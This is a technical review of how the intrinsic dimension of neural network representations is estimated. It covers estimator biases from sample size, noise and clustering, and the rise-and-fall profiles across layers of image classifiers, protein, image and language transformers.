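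More data help very slowly. Capelli (2026), in *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates from Molecular Dynamics*, worked out the rate. The distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), because a ball that holds about one of *N* points has a volume of about 1/*N*. Curvature and uneven density change the count in a small ball by a fraction proportional to r². There is no change proportional to *r*, because a density that rises in one direction falls in the opposite one and the two effects cancel. Putting the two facts together gives

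estimate ≈ d + C · N^(−2/d)

where *C* depends on the shape and density of the cloud, and is negative when the estimate is too low. To halve the error one needs 2^(d/2) times as many points. That is twice as many for *d* = 2, 32 times as many for *d* = 10, 4,096 times for *d* = 24, and about 34 million times for *d* = 50. Near an edge the cancellation fails, and the error shrinks only as N^(−1/d).

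Capelli tested the formula on simulations of alanine dipeptide, a small molecule, describing each configuration by the 45 distances among its ten heavy (non-hydrogen) atoms. Ten atoms have 30 coordinates, six of which only fix the molecule's position and orientation, so the true dimension is 24. TwoNN estimated 7.6 from 100 configurations and 15.6 from 200,000, and the estimate was still rising. Fitting the formula with one, two and three correction terms and extrapolating to infinite *N* gave 24.8, 23.5 and 25.3. The first two fits had error bars of 0.02 and 0.09, too small to include 24, so the spread between the fits is a better guide to the uncertainty than they are. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one molecule whose dimension was known beforehand. Capelli also concludes that TwoNN values from samples of different sizes are not directly comparable, which does not depend on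 the extrapolation.

Because of this shortfall, papers that report dimensions above about 20 often call them lower bounds. Facco and colleagues had tested TwoNN on clouds of up to 20 dimensions, and beyond that range the underestimate is large at the usual sample sizes. The label is only a rule of thumb, since uneven density or noise can also push an estimate above the true dimension. For a 20-dimensional cloud with many outlying points, Facco and colleagues got 6.05 from the full set of distance ratios and 22.16 after discarding the largest tenth. Lower bounds also cannot show which of two clouds has the higher dimension, since a cloud of at least 25 dimensions may have more than a cloud of at least 30. Schulte and Rügamer point out that comparing layers requires the bias to be consistent between them, and argue from their proof about true dimension that it is not.

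### Noise at small scales and curvature at large ones

Adding points to a noisy dataset can make the estimate worse. Facco and colleagues spread 50,000 points over a plane and added slight random scatter in 20 other directions. On random subsets of about 1,000 points, TwoNN estimated a dimension of 2. With more points, nearest neighbours were so close together that the scatter dominated the distances between them, and the estimate rose. With only a handful of points, the estimate fell towards 1, because two points always lie on a line.

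Noise matters at larger distances than one might expect when there are many coordinates. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in each of *D* coordinates. Capelli shows that it adds about 2Dσ² to every squared distance, as long as the noise is not large enough to change which points are neighbours. All the distances then look more alike, and the estimate rises by a factor of

1 + 2Dσ²/r²

where *r* is the distance to the neighbours without noise. With 4,096 coordinates and a σ of only 1% of *r*, the factor is 1.82, so a 20-dimensional cloud would appear to have about 36 dimensions. As *N* grows, *r* shrinks and this error grows as N^(+2/d), the inverse of the rate at which the error from curvature and density shrinks. The true dimension then shows up only at intermediate sample sizes, if at all. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports that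 every estimator in its tests was sensitive to noise, and describes the task as "to some extent an ill-defined problem", because a cloud with noise in every coordinate strictly has the dimension of the full space.

A trained network normally gives the same activations each time it processes the same input, so "noise" in its representations usually means small variation in directions that the researcher considers unimportant. Whether to count these directions depends on the question. Facco and colleagues give the example of a large molecule, whose atoms can all move a little in every direction. An ideal estimator with unlimited data would count three dimensions per atom, which they call irrelevant in practice because most of these movements are tiny. They want to count only the directions in which the molecule moves appreciably. Capelli instead extrapolates to the limit dimension, in which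 the tiny movements count as much as the large ones. Both aims are valid, but they can lead to very different numbers for the same molecule.

Large neighbourhoods also cause errors, making the estimate either too high or too low. On a ring, the straight-line distance to a point is shorter than the path along the curve, so the number of points within distance *r* grows faster than *r*. If the neighbourhood reaches an angle θ to each side, the estimate is tan(θ/2) / (θ/2), with θ in radians. This is 1.02 for 30 degrees and 1.27 for 90 degrees, although the true dimension is 1. On a rolled-up sheet, a ball wider than the gap between two turns also includes points from the next turn. Once the ball contains the whole cloud, the count stops growing and the estimate drops to zero.

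### Thinning, varying *k* and looking for a plateau

Researchers check for these errors by subsampling the data or increasing *k*. The two are nearly equivalent, because halving the number of points enlarges a neighbourhood about as much as doubling *k*. Doimo plots both kinds of result against the number of points divided by the average rank of the neighbours. On 6,742 images of the handwritten digit one, the estimates from all the estimators compared rose from 8 to 13 as the neighbourhoods shrank. The previously accepted range for these images, 8 to 11, is narrower than this change.

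At large scales, thinning leaves too few points for a reliable estimate. In one experiment in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2021), a cloud of 50,000 points had to be halved repeatedly, down to subsets of 12, before neighbours were far enough apart, and the TwoNN estimate became biased. GRIDE used all 50,000 points at the same scale and did much better.

Cheng and colleagues chose *k* by looking for a plateau by eye for each combination of language model and corpus, and used the same *k* for all layers. Their choices for ordinary text clustered around *k* = 32, which means comparing the distances to the 32nd and 64th neighbours. When they halved and doubled *k* as a check, the curves across layers kept their shape and the values changed very little.

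This check catches abrupt changes but not slow drift. Between 100 and 200,000 points, Capelli's estimates rose by about 0.7 for each doubling of the sample, while remaining 8 to 16 below the true dimension. Over a single doubling, this rise could be mistaken for a plateau. The drift is slowest in the high-dimensional clouds where the shortfall is largest, so a plateau is convincing only if it extends over many doublings. In the image classifier ResNet152, with 90,000 images, Doimo found that the estimates instead fell as the neighbourhoods grew, most strongly at the layers with the highest values. The height of a peak in the ID profile relative to the surrounding layers therefore depends on the scale.

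### Clouds made of clusters

A cloud can also contain groups of points, and then the estimate depends on whether a neighbourhood is larger or smaller than a group. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, studied this with the last-token representations of texts that end in a chosen word. They took four-sentence passages from English Wikipedia, cut each off at a noun in the fourth sentence, and built eleven datasets of 10,000 passages each. In the first, all passages end in the same noun. The others use 25, 50, 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 different nouns, each equally often. The preceding sentences vary in every dataset, so the datasets differ by design only in the variety of final words.

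Osman and colleagues estimated the dimension with GRIDE at every layer of Qwen3-8B, a language model with 36 layers. They used six neighbourhood sizes from 16 to 512. Their *k* is the rank of the farther of the two neighbours, so *k* = 128 compares the 64th and the 128th. (In the notation of Cheng and colleagues this would be *k* = 64.)

At each neighbourhood size *k*, datasets with few nouns had low estimates of intrinsic dimension at all layers, and within this group the estimates were higher for datasets with fewer nouns. Datasets with many nouns had high estimates, which rose with the number of nouns until they levelled off. One dataset in between had estimates near those of the low group in the early layers and in line with the high group by the last layer. At larger *k*, the dataset in between was one with fewer nouns.

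The explanation is a matter of counting. Representations of the same word in different contexts tend to be closer to one another than to those of other words, so each noun forms a cluster of *m* points, where *m* is 10,000 divided by the number of nouns. If *k* is smaller than *m*, both neighbours that GRIDE uses can come from the point's own cluster. The estimate then describes how one word's representation varies with its context, which Osman and colleagues call the local regime. If *k*/2 is at least *m*, both neighbours must belong to other words, and the estimate describes how the words are arranged relative to one another, the global regime. In between, the nearer neighbour can lie inside the cluster and the farther one cannot. The switch begins where *k* = *m*, or, with *N* points in total, at

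number of different words = N / k

For 10,000 points this is 625 words at *k* = 16, 78 at *k* = 128 and 20 at *k* = 512.

This account predicts that only the ratio k/m matters. Osman and colleagues plotted the estimates against k/m at four layers, and the curves for all six neighbourhood sizes fell onto a single line that rose through k/m = 1, without any fitted parameters. The match was somewhat noisier at the final layer. They also found the switch at the predicted point in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and four sizes of Pythia from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It also appeared with the Levina–Bickel estimator and with a dataset that mixed nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and names.

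The levelling off follows from the same counting. At least 1 − (m−1)/k of a point's *k* neighbours must belong to other words. At *k* = 512 this share is 99.4% with 2,500 nouns and 99.8% with 5,000, so adding nouns hardly changes the neighbourhoods. In the local regime, the dimension rises with fewer nouns. Osman and colleagues conjecture that this happens because a larger cluster covers more of the ways in which context changes a word's representation. Capelli's result suggests a simpler contributing cause, because a cluster with more points has closer neighbours, and the estimate usually rises with the number of points.

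The clusters loosen in the later layers. Osman and colleagues measured the share of a point's m − 1 nearest neighbours that had the same final word. This share was close to 100% in the early and middle layers. By the last layer it had fallen to between 20% and 40% in the most varied datasets, still far above chance. The dataset at the switching point showed a sharp second peak in the late layers, which Osman and colleagues attribute to this loosening rather than to a general property of the model. The broader peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes and at all scales, so the choice of *k* does not explain it.

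The effect can reverse a conclusion about language. Osman and colleagues first compared 10,000 texts ending in nouns with 10,000 ending in prepositions, keeping the words at their natural frequencies. At *k* = 128 in Qwen3-8B, nouns had the higher dimension at nearly every layer. This is weak evidence that nouns have more varied meanings, because the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. On average, a noun occurred about 4 times and a preposition about 230 times, so the estimate for nouns was global and the estimate for prepositions was largely local. When they instead used 25 words from each class, with 400 texts per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

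Osman and colleagues conclude that the way the dataset was built produced the original difference. A large vocabulary is a real property of nouns, and a comparison could reasonably include it, but both classes would still have to be in the same regime. In the matched comparison both were in the local regime, so it shows that prepositions vary more with context than nouns do, at least in this model and for these 25 words. It does not show how the two vocabularies compare as wholes. With 43 equally frequent prepositions, *k* = 512 would be large enough to put both classes in the global regime.

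Their data come only from English Wikipedia, and they tested no model above 12 billion parameters. The counting argument applies to anything that forms clusters, such as images of the same category or texts on one topic, although topics are harder to count than words. Doimo used 90,000 images, 300 from each of 300 categories, and neighbourhoods that reached as far as the 512th neighbour. At layers where the images cluster by category, a neighbourhood that large has to include images from other categories.

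### What a comparison has to hold fixed

Two estimates are comparable only if they come from the same estimator with the same settings, the same number of points and the same *k*. If the points form groups, the number of points per group must also match, or at least be above *k* in both clouds or below *k* in both. When passages of ordinary text are grouped by their last word, group sizes fall on both sides of *k* even within a single cloud. A word that makes up 5% of running text, as "the" roughly does in English, ends about 500 of 10,000 randomly cut passages, so a neighbourhood of 64 points can lie entirely among them. If a word is rare enough to end only one passage, all that passage's neighbours end in other words. An estimate for such a corpus therefore mixes neighbourhoods within one group and neighbourhoods that span several, in proportions that depend on word frequencies.

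Cheng and colleagues' comparison of normal and shuffled text controls for vocabulary but not for scale. Shuffling the tokens keeps the frequency of every word, so vocabulary cannot explain why shuffled text had a lower dimension in the middle layers. But they chose *k* separately for each kind of text. For OLMo on a corpus of novels, they used 32 for normal text and 8 for shuffled text, and for Mistral on a mixed corpus, they used 128 for normal text and 256 for shuffled text. Measuring both kinds of text at both values of *k* for each model would separate the effect of word order from the effect of scale.

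Estimates for two point clouds may not be comparable even when both use the same number of points and the same *k*. With 10,000 points, a cell that holds one point has side 0.16 in a 5-dimensional unit cube and 0.63 in a 20-dimensional one, so the estimator works at a much larger scale in the second cloud. The shape of the cloud also affects the estimate. In tests by Binnie and colleagues, the Levina–Bickel estimator gave nearly the same estimates for a ten-dimensional cloud of uneven density and a curved six-dimensional shape.

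Comparisons between layers avoid some of these problems, because the same inputs pass through every layer and the number of points per word stays the same. But the points of one word can cluster more tightly at some layers than at others, so the same *k* may measure variation within words at one layer and differences between words at another. Researchers can test for this by computing the share of same-word neighbours at every layer, and by re-estimating the dimension profile with values of *k* well below and well above the number of points per word.

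## The rise and fall across the layers of image classifiers

Before 2019, most measurements of dimension inside neural networks came from small networks or from a few layers of large ones. That year, Ansuini and colleagues measured it across the full depth of 14 publicly available convolutional networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The networks were AlexNet (eight layers), eight VGG networks (11 to 19 layers) and five ResNets (18 to 152 layers). Gong, Boddeti and Jain also studied the dimension of image representations that year, and Schulte and Rügamer list both studies among the works that found recurring patterns.

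The seven ImageNet categories in the 2019 study were koalas, butterflies and five kinds of dog. At each layer they tested, Ansuini and colleagues ran TwoNN five times per category, each time on a random 450 of the category's 500 images. They tested only pooling layers, fully connected layers (where every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer) and the ends of ResNet blocks.

In all 14 networks the estimated intrinsic dimension rose, reached a peak or plateau, and then fell, a shape Ansuini and colleagues called a "hunchback". In the VGG and ResNet families it peaked between 100 and 120, at a relative depth of 0.2 to 0.4 (the layer's number divided by the total number of layers). When plotted against relative depth, the rising parts of these curves largely overlapped, although some of the networks were more than ten times as deep as others.

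The output layer had the lowest estimated dimension, often around ten. Ansuini and colleagues expected about this value because *d* yes-or-no values can distinguish 2^d categories, so a thousand categories need about ten. Ten is not a strict minimum, though, because a circle has one dimension and can hold a thousand distinguishable clusters. The argument also concerns the points from all categories together, while the profile was measured on one category at a time. Doimo later measured the output of ResNet152 separately for 895 categories, with 1,300 images in each, and got values from 13 to 29 with an average of 19.

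Ansuini and colleagues found the same rise and fall with their rendered images of 40 objects. In the adapted VGG-16, the estimated intrinsic dimension rose until the first pooling layer and fell at every later one, reaching about 19 at the fourth. They had retrained only the last convolutional layer and the fully connected layers, so the filters that produced this value were trained on ImageNet photographs and applied to simpler pictures.

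### Width, training and sample size

Layer width does not seem to fully explain this profile. The number of units in a VGG network also rises and then falls, but in VGG-16 the estimated dimension kept rising after the number of units had begun to drop. Magai (2023), in *Deep neural networks architectures from the perspective of manifold learning*, tested the effect of width more directly by building several kinds of convolutional network with ten blocks and 128 channels throughout, and averaging each channel over all image positions so that every representation had the same length. When these networks learned to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten categories, the persistent-homology dimension of their representations still rose and fell with depth.

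The hump also depends on training. Ansuini and colleagues found a nearly flat profile in a VGG-16 with random weights, at the low dimension of the input images. They explain that a layer with random weights acts almost like a rotation, which leaves the distances between points unchanged. But in Doimo's untrained ResNet152, the estimated dimension fell from 45 to 18 from the first convolution onwards. The two measurements differ in network, estimator and number of images (Doimo used 90,000), and it is unclear which of these explains the disagreement. Neither profile had a hump, and a random network has the same sequence of layer widths as a trained one, so width alone cannot produce the hump.

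To check whether sample size affected their estimates, Ansuini and colleagues split the set of rendered images into as many as 20 parts and estimated the dimension in each. The estimates were stable over a wide range of sample sizes, but they present results only from the fifth pooling layer onwards, where the dimension is low. They describe the values in the early and intermediate layers as probable lower bounds. The test therefore supports the low dimensions in the later layers much better than it supports the peak.

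*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) repeated the measurement on AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, using three samples of 500 images for each of seven ImageNet categories. TwoNN, the Levina–Bickel estimator and a calibrated version of GRIDE all gave a rise followed by a fall. All three rely on distances to near neighbours, so their agreement is better evidence for the shape of the profile than for its height. Schulte and Rügamer reproduced the rise separately for each category, so it does not come from averaging different curves.

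### How the profile forms during training

Ansuini and colleagues tracked intrinsic dimension across the layers of a VGG-16 as it trained on CIFAR-10, using 500 images from each of the ten categories. The estimates were initially flat across layers. Training raised them substantially in the early and intermediate layers and lowered them in the last ones. In the last hidden layer, the estimate dropped quickly and then slowly rose, although the network was not overfitting much (fitting its training images at the expense of new ones).

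Doimo observed a similar order of events in ResNet152, where the rise in the early layers was mostly complete while the fall was still developing. The network trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images), and he estimated the dimension before training, after epochs 1, 5, 8, 13 and 55, and at the end. The hump had formed by epochs 8 to 13. During the rest of training, the estimate stayed stable in roughly the first 10 to 30 layers and fell steadily in the layers towards the output.

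In Magai's networks, too, the dimension of the intermediate layers grew from epoch to epoch while that of the last layer shrank. This opposite movement of middle and late layers is one of the better supported facts about the profile, because it has been found with different networks, datasets and estimators.

### Other images and other tasks

Two of the networks that Ansuini and colleagues studied differed from the common pattern. AlexNet's estimated dimension rose less in the early layers, and a small network with two convolutional layers, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, showed no initial rise. The raw digits already had an estimated dimension of about 13. When Ansuini and colleagues randomly altered the brightness of each digit image, the input's estimated dimension dropped and a hump appeared, which is evidence that the rise depends partly on the input images.

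Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, compared natural and medical images. They trained six convolutional networks (three VGGs and three ResNets) on two-class tasks from each of eleven datasets and estimated the intrinsic dimension with the Levina–Bickel method and *k* = 20. For training sets of 1,750 images, the table gives the highest estimate across a network's layers and the relative depth where it occurs, both averaged over the six networks.

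| Dataset | Peak estimate | Relative depth of peak |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 39 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 | 0.65 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 26 | 0.77 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 14 | 0.47 |
| Chest X-rays | 34 | 0.40 |
| Knee X-rays | 26 | 0.65 |
| Breast MRI | 23 | 0.23 |
| Brain MRI | 21 | 0.40 |
| Bone and joint X-rays | 21 | 0.40 |
| Brain CT | 17 | 0.33 |
| Prostate MRI | 6 | 0.05 |

On average the peak came at a depth of 0.57 for the four natural datasets and 0.35 for the seven medical ones. Konz and Mazurowski found the same difference with other training sets of 500 images or more, and think it arises because medical tasks need less abstract features. But the two groups overlap widely. ImageNet's peak is at the same depth as those of three medical datasets, and the natural average is high mainly because of CIFAR-10 and the house numbers. Konz and Mazurowski enlarged the images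 in both of these from 32 pixels wide to 224, so their late peaks may be related to resolution. For prostate MRI the estimate peaked almost at the start of the network, so there was very little rise.

The height of the peak followed the data more closely. Across the eleven datasets, it correlated at 0.89 with the estimated dimension of the raw images and was about twice that dimension. The task or the training objective can also matter. Magai found no peak in a narrow VGG network trained to recognize ten people's faces with an objective that places the outputs on a sphere.

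### Vision transformers and self-supervised models

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Magai trained one with ten blocks on CIFAR-10. The intrinsic dimension of its representations rose through the intermediate blocks and dropped sharply at the last fully connected layer, which Magai attributes to that layer's small number of units. This is a weaker version of the pattern in convolutional networks, where the decline starts earlier. A ConvMixer, which also cuts images into patches but processes them with convolutions, behaved more like a convolutional network.

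Larger pretrained transformers come closer to the original shape. *Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors* (2026) reports a hunchback profile in DINOv2, which trained on images without labels (self-supervised training), and in CLIP, which trained to match images with captions. Schulte and Rügamer estimated intrinsic dimension in a standard vision transformer and two sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on 5,000 ImageNet images, using the vector of an extra token that gathers information about the whole image. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three models, so labels are evidently not necessary for the rise. Magai used a smaller transformer, different training data and a different estimator, so the comparison does not show why the decline begins so late in his model.

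The peak also appears with inputs that are not photographs. *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) applied pretrained vision transformers to time series and ran TwoNN on the full sample, a half, a quarter and an eighth of it. The same layer had the highest estimate each time, so in these models, at least, the peak stays in the same place as the sample shrinks, even if its height changes.

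Transformers trained to predict an image pixel by pixel are an exception. In the smallest of the three that Doimo studied, intrinsic dimension rises and falls once across the layers, but in the largest it does so twice, with a minimum in the middle of the network.

In the widest survey of self-supervised models, *IdEst*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) estimated the dimension of 33 models, but only for the final representation that goes to the classifier, so the survey gives no profiles across layers. They point out that earlier evidence from vision came largely from supervised convolutional networks. They avoid TwoNN because it assumes that points scatter at random, while self-supervised objectives can spread them out in a regular way. On 200 points spaced evenly along a helix, which has one dimension, the TwoNN estimate diverged to infinity because each point's two nearest neighbours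 were almost equally far away. This assumption also matters for the profiles above.

### What the peak values can bear

With 450 points, an estimate of 110 has a standard error of about 5, so the hump cannot be due to the chance choice of images. It reflects a real change in the distances between images, which become more alike in the early layers and less alike towards the output.

Reading the peak as about 100 directions is much harder to justify, because 500 points in a space of that dimension have no close neighbours. Magai tested the estimators on images from a generator whose number of varying inputs he could cap. TwoNN gave 28 with a cap of 32, 38 with a cap of 64 and 36 with a cap of 96, so it ranked the last two clouds in the wrong order. The true dimensions could be somewhat lower than the caps, but the persistent-homology estimates rose from 43 to 47 between those two clouds.

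TwoNN gives such low estimates for clouds of up to 96 dimensions that an estimate of 110 is unlikely to be only slightly too low. By a rough calculation, 450 points from a Gaussian cloud with equal spread in every direction would give an estimate of 110 only if the cloud had several hundred dimensions. The estimate would then grow roughly as the square root of the true dimension, so an increase from 100 to 120 would mean about 40% more dimensions. The VGG and ResNet networks may therefore differ considerably in true dimension at their peaks, even though their estimates are similar. Alternatively, the estimates may be high because the images are unusually evenly spaced for reasons unrelated to dimension, as on the helix.

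The height of the peak also depends on the estimator and the network. Konz and Mazurowski found a peak of 39 for ImageNet, about a third of the 2019 value. Their networks were trained on 1,750 images to separate two classes, instead of on more than a million images to separate a thousand. Their estimator also used each point's 20 nearest neighbours, which extend much farther than the two that TwoNN uses. Any of these differences could explain the lower peak.

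The position of the peak is less sensitive to the number of points, but its precision depends on which layers are measured. Doimo's estimates for ResNet152 were highest at layer 34, a relative depth of 0.22, which agrees with the range from 2019. However, he measured only layers 10, 34 and 142, so the true maximum could lie anywhere between layers 10 and 142.

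## The profile in transformers trained by prediction

An image classifier has to reduce each photograph to one of a fixed set of categories, and the estimated dimension of its representations falls towards the output. Many transformers learn without such labels, by predicting missing parts of their input, either hidden tokens from the context on both sides (masked modelling) or each next token from the ones before it. In most of these models the estimate also rises to a peak, usually in the first two thirds of the network. The profiles vary more after the peak, where the estimate may settle on a low plateau, climb again near the output, or decline only a little.

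### Protein and image models

Valeriani and colleagues ran TwoNN on averaged token vectors at every block (one attention step and one MLP) of two families of transformers. The ESM-2 protein models learn by masked modelling, while the Image GPT (iGPT) models generate a picture one pixel at a time, choosing each from a palette of 512 colours.

In ESM-2 models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the estimated intrinsic dimension rose to about 20, 25 and 32, respectively, within roughly the first third of the network. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the blocks, and rose again in the last blocks to about its value at the input. Larger models had higher peaks, but the plateau hardly changed, even though the vectors grew from 480 entries in the smallest model to 2,560 in the largest. An earlier study led by Facco measured distances directly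 on aligned protein sequences, without a neural network, and found 6 to 12 dimensions. The plateau is also low enough for TwoNN to be fairly accurate, so it is the best supported number in these profiles. The peak of 32 is more likely an underestimate.

On 90,000 ImageNet images, the estimated intrinsic dimension peaked at about 25, 28 and 32 in iGPT models with 76 million, 455 million and 1.4 billion parameters, respectively. In the smallest model, the estimate then fell towards the output, as in an image classifier. In the other two, it fell to about 22 at a relative depth of 0.3 to 0.4, then rose slowly to a second, lower peak near the end. In each model, the estimate was about the same at the output as at the input.

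These peaks are far below the 100 to 120 that Ansuini and colleagues found in convolutional classifiers. Valeriani and colleagues think this is partly because the smallest iGPT has only 512 numbers per vector, while convolutional layers have ten thousand to a million. The point clouds also differ, because averaging over positions discards much of the variation within an image, and the iGPT cloud mixes 300 categories while the classifier profiles used one category at a time.

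Valeriani and colleagues also measured what fraction of a point's nearest neighbours stay the same from one block to the next, which does not depend on any estimate of dimension. In ESM-2, only about half stayed the same across each block in the first 40% of the network, while more than 90% did on the plateau in the larger models. The blocks around the peak therefore rearrange the proteins much more than those on the plateau. The difference was smaller in the iGPT models, where about 70% of neighbours stayed the same across each early block and about 90% across each later one.

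The peak forms first during training. After 10,000 steps, the ESM-2 model with 650 million parameters already had a peak in its early blocks, while the rest of its profile still looked like that of an untrained network. Between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, the estimated dimension fell substantially in the plateau blocks, and in the last blocks it began to rise towards its value at the input. The profile changed little over the remaining 470,000 steps. The largest iGPT started with a flat profile and developed its first peak within 130,000 of its million steps, before the dip and the second peak. Doimo saw the same order in ResNet152.

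### Five language models

Valeriani and colleagues included one language model in a preliminary analysis. Cheng and colleagues studied five, all trained to predict the next token: OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B (the numbers give the parameters in billions). They used GRIDE to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the point clouds formed by last-token representations. The estimates were in the tens for all five models and highest for Pythia and OPT.

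The high-dimensional peak started around layer 6 or 7 of 32 in four of the models and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. Cheng and colleagues set the end of the peak at the first inflection point after the maximum, where the curve's fall begins to slow. They set its start at the layer before the maximum where the estimated dimension is about as high as at that end point. Another rule would move these boundaries, but probably not enough to make OPT's similar to those of the other models.

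OPT is also the only one of the five models that adds a position vector to each token at the input. The others encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention step. OPT is the only one that uses ReLU in its MLPs. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether either difference delays the peak.

The three corpora were Bookcorpus (novels in lower case), the Pile (a mixture that includes web pages, code and books) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). The peak began at nearly the same layer on all three but was lowest on Bookcorpus in every model. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because novels in lower case are the least similar to the models' training data. A corpus made of one kind of writing may also vary less.

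### Shuffled text and training checkpoints

A peak in intrinsic dimension could come from the architecture or from the vocabulary of the corpus. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled text, which keeps its vocabulary, the estimated dimension stayed low through all the layers, which is evidence against vocabulary as the source. So the peak requires text that makes sense, or at least text with the regularities the model learned.

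This comparison is weaker because *k* was the same for normal and shuffled text in only three of the fifteen combinations of model and corpus. But two of those three are OPT and Pythia on Bookcorpus, and Cheng and colleagues report that even the Bookcorpus peaks, the lowest of all, were significantly higher than the corresponding peaks on shuffled text. Differences in *k* therefore cannot explain the whole effect.

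Untrained models had no peak, so the architecture alone does not produce it. To see when the peak appears, Cheng and colleagues used Pythia, whose developers published copies saved during training. They compared steps 512, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 with the finished model at step 143,000. The estimated dimension grew at every layer during training, and the profile became more sharply peaked. In image classifiers and ESM-2, by contrast, training raised the estimates in the early layers but lowered them in later ones. At step 512, Cheng and colleagues used *k* = 4 on two of the corpora, compared with 32 or 64 at the later steps. Smaller neighbourhoods often give higher estimates, so the smaller *k* probably made the growth look smaller than it was.

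The peak was also higher in larger models. Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, whose vectors have 2,560, 4,096 and 5,120 components, had similar profiles on WikiText. The peak rose much more from 2.8 to 6.9 billion parameters than from 6.9 to 12 billion.

### Smaller, larger and newer models

The middle peak has appeared in several later studies of ordinary text. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used TwoNN instead of GRIDE to estimate dimension from the last tokens of 100-word WikiText passages, in five sets of 10,000. They found a peak in the middle layers of all six models they tested, which have 7 to 14 billion parameters. Three of these, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-14B and OLMo-2-13B (a successor to the OLMo model in the earlier study), had not been studied this way before. Schulte and Rügamer proved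 that the true dimension cannot rise, but their estimates rose in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Pythia-6.9B on 10,000 texts from the same corpus. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) reports that the position of the middle peak hardly depends on *k*.

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, studied six smaller models using the vectors at every token position in a sample of WikiText passages, about 1,800 per layer. The table shows the highest estimate in each model, excluding the input layer.

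| Model | Parameters | Ambient dimension | Peak, TwoNN | Peak, Levina–Bickel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
| OPT-125M | 125 million | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 1 billion | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

All six profiles rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. Mabrok calls this shape an hourglass, although it is widest in the middle. Mabrok stresses that the TwoNN peaks stay between 19 and 22 while the ambient dimension more than doubles. That is a good argument against ambient dimension as the main cause of the peak's height, but it does not rule out an effect of model size. Within each of the three families, the larger model has the higher peak by both estimators, by 0.4 to 1.4 with TwoNN and by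 2.8 to 4.1 with Levina–Bickel. With 1,800 points, the standard error of a TwoNN estimate of 20 is about 0.5, so the smallest of these differences could be noise. But the direction agrees with what Cheng and colleagues found in larger Pythia models. The small sample may also shrink the differences, because TwoNN underestimates higher dimensions by more.

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* covers the most models, 28 with open weights, including versions of Llama 2, GPT-2, Phi and Gemma. It used multiple-choice questions instead of running text and took the last token of each prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. The estimates mostly lay between 5 and 37. For each layer, the study recorded the MLP's output and the residual stream after that output was added. The estimates for the MLP outputs had a clear hump, while those for the residual stream changed more smoothly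 and were closer to a steady trend. Cheng and colleagues found their hump in the residual stream, so the study confirms their result less directly than its summary suggests. The hump in the MLP outputs appeared only where a model answered clearly better than by guessing. It was sharp on questions about cause and effect and flatter on science questions that mostly test recall.

*The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) gives profiles for Mistral 7B and for versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with up to 70 billion parameters, measured with GRIDE at *k* = 16 on the last token of a question. The profiles cover prompts with varying numbers of solved examples and models after fine-tuning (further training on the task). The number of examples made little difference in the early layers. From the middle onwards the profiles separated, and the estimates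 in the last layers were lower in the settings where representations clustered more closely by answer letter. The 28-model study also found lower estimates at the last layer as the number of examples grew. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* found higher dimensions with examples in the prompt than after fine-tuning. So the final decline is deeper when a task limits the possible outputs to a few letters, much as an image classifier is limited to its labels, and the early rise depends less on the task.

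Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP of a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension in two such models, with 3.4 and 8 billion parameters. The estimate rose through the shallow layers, peaked in the middle or later part of the network and declined gradually near the output. The profiles of the two models nearly matched when plotted against relative depth. In checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model, this shape was already visible early in training. The final decline was small enough that the estimate at the last block was usually still higher than anywhere in the first few blocks.

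Wang and colleagues used the profile to design new models, giving larger but fewer experts to the blocks with higher estimated dimension. In the 8-billion-parameter model these were blocks 6 to 15. Its average score on nine question-answering benchmarks was 56.9%, against 56.0% for the best design with the same experts in every layer. At 3.4 billion parameters the scores were 52.0% and 51.4%. Each score is averaged over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points. The gain is small but probably real. However, the design only separates early blocks from later ones, so a rule that put smaller experts in the first third of the network would have given nearly the same models without any estimate of dimension.

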